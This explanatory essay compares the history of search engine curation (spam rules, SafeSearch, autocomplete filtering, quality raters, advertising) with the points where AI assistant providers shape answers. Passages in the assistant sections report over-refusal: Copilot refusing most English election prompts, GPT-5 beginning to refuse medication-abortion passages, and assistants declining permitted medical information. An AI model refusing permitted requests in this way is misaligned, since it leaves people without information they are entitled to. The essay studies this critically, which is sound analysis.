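# What the history of search engine content curation predicts for AI assistant policies

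## How do search engines and AI assistants decide what to show?

A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of web pages. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, takes a question and writes an answer using a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Both services have to choose what to present because neither can fit everything it could show into one response. Curation means any choice about what to show, hide, rank, label or decline to give.

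Search engines filtered lightly at first, then curated far more heavily under pressure from advertisers, courts, governments and the public. AI assistant companies now deal with many of the same groups, so the history of search may help predict what assistants will and won't answer. How well it does so depends partly on where each system lets a company intervene, because a company can yield to pressure only at those points, and they differ between search engines and assistants.

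Early in 2026 the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary links, answered the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a mass of figures that took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Some experts feared that such figures might reassure people with liver disease and lead them to put off follow-up care. Google then withdrew the summary for that query but left the ordinary results in place, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google said its clinicians had found much of the disputed information to be "not inaccurate".

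### The path through a search engine

Search engines do most of their work before anyone types a question. According to Google's guide for website owners, the first step is crawling, in which automated programs follow links across the web and download the text, images and videos they find. The crawlers have to keep looking for pages because there is no central register of them. In the next step, indexing, Google's software works out what each page is about, groups near-duplicates and picks one page to represent each group. It may then store this information in the index, a very large database, but Google doesn't guarantee that any page will be included.

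When the liver question arrives, the software looks for matching pages in the index and ranks them. Hundreds of factors can affect relevance, including the searcher's location, language and device. Google doesn't accept payment for a higher rank (it sells advertisements separately). Finally, the software displays the results page, which may add to the links a short excerpt from one site, a panel of facts, an AI Overview or suggestions for further searches.

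Filtering starts with the index. Site owners can tell crawlers to stay away or ask Google not to index a page, and Google may leave out low-quality pages. Google also acts against spam, or tricks that deceive users or raise a page's ranking.

Delisting removes a page from search results but leaves it online. Google's content policies set out its grounds for delisting. Some are its own rules, such as those against publishing personal details that expose someone to fraud. Others are legal, and these removals can be limited to one country's service or to certain searches. On its German service, for example, Google removes material that illegally glorifies the Nazi party. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", it delists pages only for searches on a person's name, so a story about a surgeon's old malpractice case could disappear from a search for the surgeon but still appear in a search for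 the hospital. Where possible, Google tells the searcher that results are missing and reports the removal to Lumen, a public database of such requests.

Demotion ranks a page lower so that fewer people see it. It can follow from delisting. When Google receives many valid copyright complaints about one site, it can treat them as a sign of poor quality and rank the whole site lower. Search engines can also rank pages higher, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they treated government and World Health Organization pages as especially authoritative. For a medical question, ranking changes probably matter more than removals because they determine whether a hospital or a supplement seller comes first.

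Users can control some filtering. Google's SafeSearch setting can block explicit results, blur explicit images or be turned off. Blocking is the default when Google's systems indicate that the user may be under 18, and parents or schools can lock the setting. Google's *Automated systems built for protection* explains that even with SafeSearch off, ranking still limits pornographic results for queries that don't seek them. SafeSearch also does not govern generated answers. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* pointed out in July 2026 that Google does not document the setting as a way to disable them. A school can therefore enforce SafeSearch while its pupils still receive AI Overviews.

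Google also curates autocomplete, the list of predicted queries that appears as someone types. It blocks predictions about health claims that could be medically hazardous, so a person who begins typing about a dangerous liver "cleanse" may get no help finishing the phrase. But Google stresses that people can still complete the search.

A search engine can also leave the results unchanged and add a warning. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* describes adding warnings and public service announcements where results may include harmful or misleading information. Bing also looks for signs of risk in the query. Microsoft Bing's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World* lists medical emergencies, self-harm and eating disorders among the situations in which a searcher may need such help.

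Google applies stricter rules to results the more they look like answers. It bans material that contradicts medical consensus from panels, predictions and results read aloud, but not from ordinary web results, because people may think these features are of higher quality than a plain link. A page promising that herbs will cure cirrhosis can remain among the links, while Google's policy keeps the same claim out of a fact panel. Assistants face this problem on a larger scale, since almost everything they produce looks like an answer.

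### The path through an assistant

The process that produces an assistant's answer to the liver question also begins long before the user asks it. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (2025), Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, map the stages at which a company can shape the answer.

An AI assistant's answers are based on its training data, a huge collection of text from which the model learns patterns. The more often an idea appears in that text, the more likely it is to appear in answers. Developers decide which sources to include and how much weight to give each one. They can also filter the data, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 with automated classifiers. Leaving material out creates a gap in what the model has learned rather than a refusal in the usual sense. The model may respond to that gap by admitting ignorance, declining to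 answer, or writing something plausible but false.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with smaller, selected sets of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. At this stage, a model can learn to refuse all or part of a request. For example, an assistant might give the normal ranges for a liver test but decline to interpret one patient's results. Declining to give the ranges as well would be over-refusal if the provider's own policy allows the assistant to give them.

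OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which supply the permissible part of an answer and leave out the harmful detail. If someone asks how much paracetamol it takes to destroy a liver, a safe completion could explain the maximum daily dose, the danger of exceeding it and where to get urgent help, without describing how to cause fatal damage. A refusal would withhold the useful warning too.

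The next influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The provider might use it to tell the model to recommend a doctor whenever someone mentions test results, or never to offer a diagnosis. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to prioritise system instructions over those of outside developers, and developers' instructions over the user's. A provider can rewrite a system prompt far faster than it can retrain a model. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation; a day later it named falling birth rates. Çetin and colleagues attribute the change to new system prompts from xAI rather than to random variation.

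Many assistants then consult the web. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for relevant documents, picks out passages and gives them to the model along with the question. As with a search engine, the results depend on which pages the system can reach, how it ranks them and which snippets it passes on. Often a search engine does the retrieval. Microsoft, for instance, builds its Copilot Search answers on Bing's results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* reports that a site that breaks Bing's rules for webmasters may lose visibility in search, lose eligibility for "grounding" (use as source material for AI answers) or drop out of the index. Curation of search can therefore also affect what an assistant finds.

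Publishers also have some say in what appears. The UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let them withdraw from AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search, and Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). If a hospital opted out, its page on liver tests could stay near the top of the links without contributing to the summary above them. When an assistant's search finds nothing usable, it may decline to answer for lack of a source or rely on what it learned in training.

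The choice of passages matters a good deal for medical questions. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, found that Google's AI features gave forum and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions and answered the same question differently from one search to the next. In a ranked list, the reader can at least see that one link leads to a hospital and another to a forum.

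Filters run alongside the finished model. An input filter can block a user's question before the model answers, and an output filter can replace the draft answer with a stock message. OpenAI runs automated monitors on GPT-5's prompts, outputs and calls to outside tools. It also uses software and human reviewers to check accounts for repeated or serious breaches of its policies.

AI Forensics found one such filter in Microsoft's Copilot before the 2024 European Parliament elections. When its researchers asked Copilot about the elections, the web page's code contained, in place of the usual block for an answer, a "meta-disclaimer" and a fixed sentence directing the user to Bing. Copilot refused 90% of the English prompts but only 28% of the German ones. A provider that set its filter to catch medical terms could block a question about the liver in the same way, even if the model behind the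 filter would have answered well.

### Moderating behaviour and moderating content

Çetin and colleagues sort all these measures into two types. Moderating behaviour means shaping how the model acts, mostly before release, through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and general guidelines. Moderating content means controlling a system already in use, with classifiers, blocklists, filters and hurried changes to its instructions. For the liver question, moderating behaviour might mean teaching the model to mention that normal ranges vary between patients, while moderating content might mean blocking the answer entirely.

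The line between moderating behaviour and moderating content blurs, as Çetin and colleagues acknowledge. System prompts are hard to classify because standing guidelines for the whole system count as moderating behaviour, while an ad hoc rewrite like Grok's counts as moderating content, although both may use the same mechanism. The distinction is still useful because different companies can control the two kinds of moderation. When Microsoft put Copilot into Bing, OpenAI had trained the underlying model and Microsoft ran its own filters around it. Anyone unhappy with a refusal would first have to work out which company was responsible for it.

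It can be difficult to tell from the outside whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model itself. A stock message suggests a filter, whereas a learned refusal tends to vary with the wording of the prompt. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals over time by asking models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems tested. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion, a change that OpenAI had not announced. The method is good at detecting changes in how a model handles encyclopedic medical text, but less suited to establishing why they happened. It also relies on an odd request that few patients would ever make.

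The table lists the two sets of interventions side by side. Interventions in the same row come at roughly similar moments but are not equivalent.

| Moment | Search engine | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering material | Exclusion from the index | Selection, weighting and filtering of training data |
| Setting preferences | Demotion of some sites, promotion of others | Fine-tuning, which can teach refusals and safe completions |
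| Applying standing rules | SafeSearch, which the user can often change | System prompt, which the provider writes |
| Choosing sources | Delisting, sometimes for one country or one name | Exclusion or low ranking of pages in retrieval |
| Receiving the question | Suppressed autocomplete suggestions | Input filter |
| Presenting the result | Warning labels; withdrawal of a snippet or AI Overview | Output filter or stock refusal |
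| Afterwards | Penalties against a site | Action against a user's account |

### Who is legally responsible for the result

Much of the pressure on search engines and AI assistants comes from intermediary liability, a service's legal responsibility for material that others created. For example, if a clinic publishes a false range for a liver test and a search engine links to it, intermediary liability law determines whether a patient harmed by the error can sue the search engine as well as the clinic.

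In the United States, Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects online services from most claims over content supplied by others and over good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. It does not cover intellectual property claims. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act set up a notice-and-takedown system, in which a service avoids liability by removing material after a valid complaint.

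The EU regulates online intermediaries through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. A company that hosts other people's material is generally not liable for it as long as the company does not know the material is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. A search engine with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU can also be designated a "very large online search engine" (VLOSE), which must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society. The European Commission designated Bing in April 2023, and Copilot came under the same duties as part of Bing. Microsoft has nonetheless argued that most of what it does to Copilot's answers is not "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users do not supply those answers.

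Legal protection for intermediaries is difficult to apply to generated text. It rests on the idea that somebody else wrote the offending words, but an AI Overview that misstates a liver range may do so in a sentence that appears on no other website. The American law firm Benesch noted a growing debate over how Section 230 applies to AI summaries in search (*The Potential Applicability of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, 2024). A German court has since held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026).

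## How did search engines come to curate so heavily?

Search companies adopted many of their controls without a court order or a law requiring them to. Filtering grew more in some parts of search than in others, so the common description of a steady climb from almost none to a great deal is only partly right. Google, which supplies most of the evidence, gives much the same grounds for removing an ordinary web page now as it did in 2021. It made larger changes to features such as autocomplete, where it came to police many more subjects, and to its ranking, which now includes far more judgement about quality.

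### Spam and the "minimal" start

Google registered its domain name in 1997 and made its reputation by counting links. A link from a good page is a clue that the page it points to can be trusted, and Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) still use this as their example of a ranking signal. But counting links also gives site owners a reason to manufacture them. By April 2003 Google was cracking down on links traded between sites with the same owner, and on text and links hidden from human readers. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly introduced "nofollow", a tag that marks a link as one search engines shouldn't count as an endorsement.

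So early curation was minimal only with respect to subject matter. A rule against hidden text applies equally to a page about mortgages and a page about vaccines. But without any action against spam, the top results would have gone to whoever cheated most, and it's hard to see how Google could have been usable without some filtering.

The line between cheating and poor quality soon blurred. In February 2011 Google launched Panda, a ranking update that affected 12% of searches. Panda demoted sites that copied other people's material, sites that carried a lot of advertising for little content, and "content farms", which publish large numbers of cheaply produced articles on popular search topics. A content farm's articles may be accurate and original but dull, so in demoting them Google was judging whether a page deserved readers as well as whether its owner had cheated.

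In April 2012, Google's Penguin update again targeted manipulated links. Early versions punished sites for bad links, while the 2016 version just ignored the links. With that version, Google also merged Penguin, until then a separate system, into its main ranking software. In March 2024 it did the same with its "helpful content" system, which it had introduced in 2022 to demote pages written mainly to rank well.

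That made the growth of curation harder to measure from outside. Google gave a percentage for Panda's effect, but the public record of its recent updates is mostly start and end dates. The June 2026 spam update, for instance, took two days to roll out.

### SafeSearch

Google introduced SafeSearch in 2000, when it faced calls to keep sexually explicit material out of its results. The full filter was optional. Software classified pages as explicit and removed them from the results without human review.

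In April 2003 Edelman, a researcher at Harvard Law School's Berkman Center, published *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch*, probably the first independent test of the filter. Edelman ran about 2,500 searches with the filter on and off and collected 15,796 addresses that appeared only in the unfiltered results. Many had nothing to do with sex. SafeSearch left out the Library of Congress's index of legislation, the Israeli prime minister's office, a number of schools and a page called *Hardcore Visual Basic Programming*. It omitted the peer-reviewed *Electronic Journal of Human Sexuality* but kept a scientific society devoted to the same subject. It removed at least one of the top ten results from 16% of searches for American states and their capitals.

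Edelman chose the search terms ad hoc, so these numbers don't measure SafeSearch's overall error rate. About 27% of the missing pages were absent from Google's cache, its store of page copies, and SafeSearch seems to have dropped any page it couldn't check there. For the rest, Edelman pointed to a trade-off in all such filters, which usually block more harmless pages when they let through less pornography. Google had leaned towards blocking. Its help pages had instructions for reporting an explicit page that SafeSearch had missed, but not a harmless one it had blocked, although Google added that procedure by 10 April.

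This is much the same mistake as over-refusal by an assistant, and it occurred in one of Google's earliest filters for a particular subject. It was harder to notice in search because when SafeSearch removed a result, the next one moved up to take its place. Someone whose assistant refuses a question at least knows that it has refused.

Google let people choose strict filtering, moderate filtering or none until December 2012, when it removed the option to turn filtering off. The Next Web's *Google tweaks image search algorithm and SafeSearch option* (2012) reported that searches for explicit pictures had stopped returning them, for users in the US and elsewhere. Google denied censoring anything. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Google Tweaks Image Search to Make Porn Harder to Find*, it said people could still find adult content but might have to be "more explicit" in their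 queries. Couts, of Digital Trends, doubted that any search for "boobs" had ever been ambiguous, and recommended Bing, which still let users turn its filter off.

Google has an Off setting again, although Blur is now the default for most adults. But the idea behind the 2012 change remains. Google's ranking limits pornography even with SafeSearch off, so Google now makes part of a choice that used to be the user's.

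Google's strict SafeSearch setting has also loosened in places. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Allowing Searches For Sex On Strict SafeSearch* relayed a complaint from a company that provided internet access to 15,000 school students. Strict mode had begun to return images for the query "sex", which it used to block, though it still blocked "porn". The company wanted the old behaviour back, although a student looking for sex education might well have preferred the change.

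### Autocomplete

Google tried out search suggestions in 2004 and added them to its main site in 2008. Its filtering of those suggestions became a public controversy in September 2010, when it launched Instant, a feature that loaded results as the user typed. The hacker magazine *2600* compiled a list of terms for which Instant showed nothing until the user pressed Enter. The list included "lesbian", "bisexual" and the name of the band Barenaked Ladies, while "sadist" worked normally.

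The filtering began before the controversy. According to *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* (Boulton, 2010), a Google spokesperson said that autocomplete had worked this way for a few years. Google also partly explained the odder omissions, saying its software could hide a suggestion if the pages it led to looked pornographic, even when the words themselves broke no rule.

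By April 2011 the rules had become hard to follow, judging by Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work*. Google hid hateful suggestions about "protected" groups but had not published autocomplete's list of those groups. It added nationalities to the list in May 2010, so that typing "americans are" produced no suggestions, but less than a year later that filter seemed to be off. For a while "islam is" had produced no suggestions either, while the same phrase about other religions brought up insults. Google said this was human error, because someone had wrongly assumed that the rules protected religions.

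In January 2011 Google also stopped suggesting terms that it linked closely with piracy. One was "BitTorrent", the name of both a file-sharing method and a San Francisco software company, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Removes Piracy-Related Terms From Instant Search*. The websites stayed in the search results. Danny Sullivan, the journalist who wrote Search Engine Land's account of autocomplete, suspected that the change was an easy concession to film studios and television networks, which were accusing Google of supporting piracy and seeking help from Congress. That seems plausible, and it's a reason to be wary of calling such rules "voluntary", since a company may adopt one to head off a demand before anyone has the power to enforce it.

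The next big expansion came in April 2018. Until then, the policy on hateful predictions had covered race, religion, disability and a few other characteristics. Google extended it to any prediction that people could reasonably perceive as hateful or prejudiced, whatever the target. It also began removing predictions that seemed to glorify or trivialise violence or that disparaged its victims. It made exceptions for compelling public interest, and for an offensive song or book title if the prediction included a word such as "lyrics" to show what the searcher was looking for.

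Before the 2020 US presidential election, Google then began removing autocomplete predictions that someone could read as a claim for or against a candidate or party, or as a claim about how to vote or whether the vote was legitimate (Fox Business, *Google scrubs biased autocomplete suggestions from 2020 election searches*). The rule applied to accurate claims as well as false ones. That makes sense for a feature that shows a few words with no source or context, but it would be drastic for a service that writes whole answers.

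In July 2024, one of these filters stopped autocomplete from offering predictions about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, explained in a letter to a US senator that Google's systems blocked predictions about hypothetical political violence against current figures, and that nobody had updated them after the shooting. Google then loosened the filter for a range of predictions rather than fixing this one by hand. A separate fault had suppressed predictions for "President Donald", but it also affected searches for Barack Obama and "vice president k", which counts against the suspicion that Google had singled out Trump.

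These rules barely inconvenience searchers, who can still type the whole query, and that is probably one reason Google was willing to make the rules so broad. If an assistant applied an equally broad rule to its answers, users would have no similar workaround.

### Human raters

Google also pays people, called search quality raters, to judge its results. They work for outside contractors and must pass a test on a manual that Google writes. In the manual, Google tells them to apply the cultural standards of the place they represent and to leave out their own political and religious views. The manual leaked in 2011, and Google released the full version in November 2015, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) reported.

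Raters give each search result two ratings. "Needs Met" measures how useful the result is for a particular search. A page about the Turkish city of Batman fails to meet the needs of someone in California who types "batman", however good the page is. "Page Quality" measures how well a page achieves its purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest. To judge this, raters look into the effort behind the page, the reputation of the site and its author, and four qualities that Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T: experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust.

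Google does not treat any type of page as better than another, and a humour page can earn the highest rating. A page with a harmful or deceptive purpose gets the lowest rating, but raters aren't supposed to give it to material that is merely controversial, one-sided or distasteful.

The standards are higher for what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" pages. Search Engine Land's *In Quality Raters’ Handbook, Google Adds Higher Standards* described an early version, which defined these as pages that could affect the reader's own physical, financial or other well-being. Examples included medical information, shops that take card payments and advice on major decisions such as parenting. In July 2022 Google replaced a list of seven categories with a general test of how much harm a topic could do, according to Search Engine Land (2022). The 2023 wording also covers "the welfare or well-being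 of society", which extends well beyond the individual reader and could bring in almost any serious political subject.

Google also added rules on offensive material. Search Engine Journal described an "Upsetting-Offensive" category for pages that promote hatred of a group, contain racial slurs or graphic violence, or explain how to carry out harmful acts such as human trafficking. Google's example was a search by someone who wanted accurate history of the Holocaust. A later revision expanded the criteria for the lowest ratings to include more content that might spread hate, according to Search Engine Land's *Change log*, which compares the old and new texts.

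### How a rating reaches the ranking

According to Google's documents, raters evaluate proposed changes to the software and also score individual pages, but a page's score doesn't set its rank. People who describe this system often wrongly say that raters don't score individual pages.

The usual process begins when engineers propose a change. Google gives a group of raters a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches. In a side-by-side test, a rater sees two sets of results, one with the change and one without, and explains which is better. Raters also score the pages in the results, and Google combines the scores to see whether the change helped. It may then try the change on a small share of real users, often 0.1% at first, and compare their clicks with those of a control group. Engineers, data scientists and lawyers review the evidence before the change goes live.

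If the change gives more weight to medical credentials and raters prefer the new results, a hospital's page on liver disease may rise and a supplement seller's may fall across thousands of searches that no rater saw. Nobody has marked the supplement seller down by name, so Google can accurately say that ratings are "not used directly for search ranking".

That statement leaves out a second way that ratings affect rankings, which the 2023 guidelines mention briefly. Ratings also improve Google's systems by giving them "positive and negative examples of search results". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) gave more detail in its remedies decision in the government's monopoly case against Google. It described two ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, that depend mainly on records of searches and clicks and on scores from human raters. A model trained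 on those scores can learn what raters tend to favour and apply it to pages no rater has visited. Google's account is therefore right about any single page, but it understates how much raters influence the ranking.

The scores Google's raters gave ordinary search results probably also affect which pages Gemini reads when it looks something up on the web. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google grounds its Gemini models in web results from a tool called FastSearch, which relies on signals from RankEmbed. The court did not say how much the rater scores count compared with the clicks, so the size of their influence is unknown.

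### COVID-19

Google already held health pages to a stricter standard when the pandemic began in 2020. Its 2023 guidelines include an example much like COVID-19. A page about seasonal flu, on a medical site with an excellent reputation, earns the highest rating because flu puts many people in hospital and kills some of them. When search engines promoted official pages on COVID-19, they applied a similar idea to one subject, more forcefully and far more visibly.

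A blog post that contradicted official advice could stay in the index and still lose nearly all its readers, because few people scroll past a screen of results from health agencies. The case for ranking official sources first in an emergency is strong, since a false cure can kill someone before better information reaches them. But a ranking that relies on official sources also repeats their mistakes and delays, which is a real drawback when scientists are still working out how a disease spreads.

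The reach of Google's pandemic measures is difficult to quantify. Its content policies don't mention COVID-19 or give the number of searches or pages affected. The closest provision is the medical-consensus rule for search features, which Google last updated in September 2023. By 2023 Google was also describing direct access to information from governments and intergovernmental organisations as a standard part of its approach to quality. It is unclear whether the pandemic caused this or only made it more prominent.

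### What grew, and by how much

Evidence of steady growth is weakest for the removal of ordinary web pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google Search Content Policies In One Place* (2021) listed five grounds for removal that applied to all results: child sexual abuse material, highly personal information, spam, requests from site owners and valid legal requests. Google lists the same five today. Removals could still have risen sharply under the same list, particularly for copyright, but Google's policy page gives no total for pages removed under its own rules and only refers readers to a transparency report for details of legal removals.

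Removals can now also lower the ranking of the rest of a site. In September 2023, Google documented that it removes child sexual abuse material and demotes everything on sites with a high proportion of it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Spam Policies & Ranking Systems Guide Updated For CSAM Content* (2023). That December, it explained how it handles sites with a lot of non-consensual explicit imagery. It was already demoting sites with "exploitative removal practices" if it had to process many removals of personal information from them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How It Handles Non-Consensual Explicit Imagery* (2023).

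The range of subjects has grown much more clearly, and autocomplete has the best record of it.

| Year | Grounds for hiding a suggestion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Pornography, violence, hate speech | Boulton |
| 2011 | Pornography, hate or violence, personal information, piracy, legal orders | Search Engine Land |
| 2018 | Sexually explicit, hateful, violent or dangerous predictions; also spam, piracy and legal requests | Google |
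| 2020 | Wider rules on candidates, parties and voting | Fox Business |
| 2026 | Seven general categories, including harassment, terrorism and profanity, plus elections, hazardous health claims, sensitive terms about named people, and unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing | Google |

The increase from three grounds to eleven somewhat overstates the change. Google's 2010 list was a spokesperson's summary and left out legal removals, even though French courts had already ordered some that year. Some of the later categories also subdivide older ones. But elections and health claims were new subjects that required a different kind of decision. Deciding which health claims are hazardous requires some knowledge of medicine, whereas software can recognise most pornography without any knowledge of the world.

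There are many figures on judgement in ranking, but most measure effort, such as the number of raters. A Google video, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*, mentioned over 10,000 raters. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2022) listed about 14,000, and the 2023 edition listed about 16,000, including about 7,000 in North America and only 1,000 in Latin America. Google warns that the totals vary with its operational needs.

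According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live traffic experiments in 2023. These led to 4,781 launches, barely more than the 4,725 changes Google reported for 2022. Many launches, such as a better spelling corrector, are not curation in any controversial sense.

The raters' manual has grown too, from 125 pages in the 2011 leak to 160 in 2015 and 182 in September 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition clarified the "Your Money or Your Life" definitions and added examples for rating AI Overviews. The added length doesn't necessarily make the manual stricter. In Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025), a Google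 spokesperson called the update minor and said it didn't change the rating guidance. Raters were to judge AI Overviews by much the same standards Google had already written for featured snippets and knowledge panels.

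## What have advertisers changed?

In the early years of search, advertisers could buy a place in the results themselves. In July 2001 Commercial Alert, an American campaign group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleging that seven search companies put advertisements into their results without clearly disclosing them. The seven included AltaVista, AOL Time Warner and Microsoft, but not Google.

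In its reply, the FTC (2002) distinguished paid placement, where a site pays to rank higher than it would on relevance alone, from paid inclusion, where a site pays to get into the index or to get there sooner. Both kinds of payment affected what searchers saw.

Of the 12 search sites the companies ran, 11 grouped paid placements separately from other results, often at the top. Many sites used a fairly clear label such as "Sponsored Links", but others used "News", "Resources" or "Spotlight", or no label at all. FTC staff thought none of the companies selling paid inclusion explained it adequately.

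The staff recommended clear labels but no formal action, and they left open whether anyone had broken the law. They didn't ask the companies to stop selling places in search results. They argued that people could reasonably assume search engines still ranked pages by relevance, because search engines had always done so. In a survey they cited, 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. The companies had a reason to keep quiet, since 30% of users in the same survey said they would be less likely to use a search engine that clearly told them about such payments.

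By 2013 the ads had become harder to spot. A journalist who had covered search since 1996 had already told the FTC that it was failing to enforce its guidelines, in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*. That June, FTC staff wrote to Google, Yahoo, Bing and other search engines about "a decline in compliance", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013). The staff warned that nearly half of searchers did not recognise top-of-page ads as ads, The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC warns Google, Yahoo, and Bing against 'deceiving' users* reported. They wanted an unambiguous text label and either stronger shading, a prominent border or both, according to Mondaq's *Distinguishing advertising from search results*. Engle (2013), an FTC official, also asked specialised search engines to make clear when payment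 had influenced the results themselves.

An ad at the top of the page works much like paid placement for someone who misses the label, even if the search engine hasn't changed its own ranking. Advertising has also affected the ranking indirectly, because Google's Panda update demoted some sites for filling their pages with ads.

### The Canadian pharmacies

The best-documented case of Google turning advertisers away began with a criminal investigation. According to the Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google knew as early as 2003 that pharmacies generally could not legally ship prescription drugs from Canada to the United States. It blocked pharmacies in other foreign countries from advertising to Americans but let Canadian ones continue, and until 2009 it helped some of them improve their ads and websites. Many of the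 Canadian pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation without requiring a valid prescription, and Google was on notice that many charged extra for this.

Investigators learned of the practice from the main target of an unrelated fraud case, who had fled to Mexico and advertised illegal drug sales through Google there. After his capture, he explained how he had done it, and the government set up undercover websites to advertise drugs in the same way. When Google found out about the investigation in 2009, it began to require pharmacy advertisers to be certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose scheme did not certify Canadian pharmacies. It also hired an outside company to help catch advertisers who evaded its screening.

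In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million, which represented its revenue from the ads plus the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. Orrick's *Google's $500 Million Pharmaceutical Advertising Settlement* (2011) explains that Google also had to require the certification and improve its automated and manual screening. *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011) reports that Google said it had banned the ads "some time ago" but, in hindsight, should not have allowed them.

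The terms the Department announced dealt with advertising. They did not require Google to delist or demote anyone, so a pharmacy that lost its ads could still appear in the ordinary search results.

The case also shows that advertisers do not always make a service more cautious. They may want respectable surroundings, but each also wants the service to accept its own ads. For six years, the pharmacies' money gave Google a reason to be lenient, and Google became stricter only after prosecutors intervened.

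### Why search ads cause less worry about what is next to them

Advertisers set rules, known as brand suitability, about the content their ads may appear beside. These rules matter less in search than on video or social media, probably because advertisers buy the space differently.

A company that makes running shoes can buy the keyword "running shoes" on a search engine, and its ad will appear when someone types those words. The company has chosen the context, so it can easily guess what else will be on the page. On a video service, it might instead buy an audience, such as adults who like sport, and its ad will appear with whatever those people watch, which could be a marathon or a rant about immigrants. If the service shares its ad revenue with the person ranting, viewers could fairly say that the shoe company is paying for the rant. A search engine doesn't share ad revenue with the sites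 in its ordinary results.

An airline won't want to advertise to people searching for news of a plane crash, but it can avoid advertising on that query without asking the search engine to change the results. An advertiser that objects to a video on social media may have to press the platform to act. Advertisers have therefore probably had less influence on search results than on what social media companies allow.

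Ads in ChatGPT, like search ads, respond to what the user is asking about. But according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI's system writes the queries it matches ads to, advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts. The conversations can also be far more personal than a search. Demand Gen Report's *Ads Are Coming to AI Chatbots. Can the Industry Verify Them?* gives financial stress and family planning as examples of what people discuss at length with a chatbot. Advertisers therefore have more reason to worry about where their ads appear than they do in search, and they are less able to check.

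### ChatGPT's changing rules

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* connected the decision to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers, and said that they could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

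OpenAI soon narrowed that last promise. It published its first full set of ad rules in March, and in April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that involve medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI calls this "a more precise approach" in the change log of its *Ad policies* (2026). It still blocks ads in conversations about grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship, urgent legal trouble, or a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend.

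Under these rules, someone who asks for the normal range of a liver test might see an ad for a testing company, but someone who writes that their father has cirrhosis should not. OpenAI considers whether the sensitive subject is central to the conversation, so a passing mention doesn't necessarily keep ads out. The distinction is sensible in principle, but people often ask general medical questions because of a personal worry they don't mention.

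OpenAI had left room for the change, because its February promise was about a test and it said it would expand as its safeguards matured. In its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI now promises to keep ads away from "personal health" rather than health in general. But the original announcement still had the broader wording in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have misunderstood the current rules.

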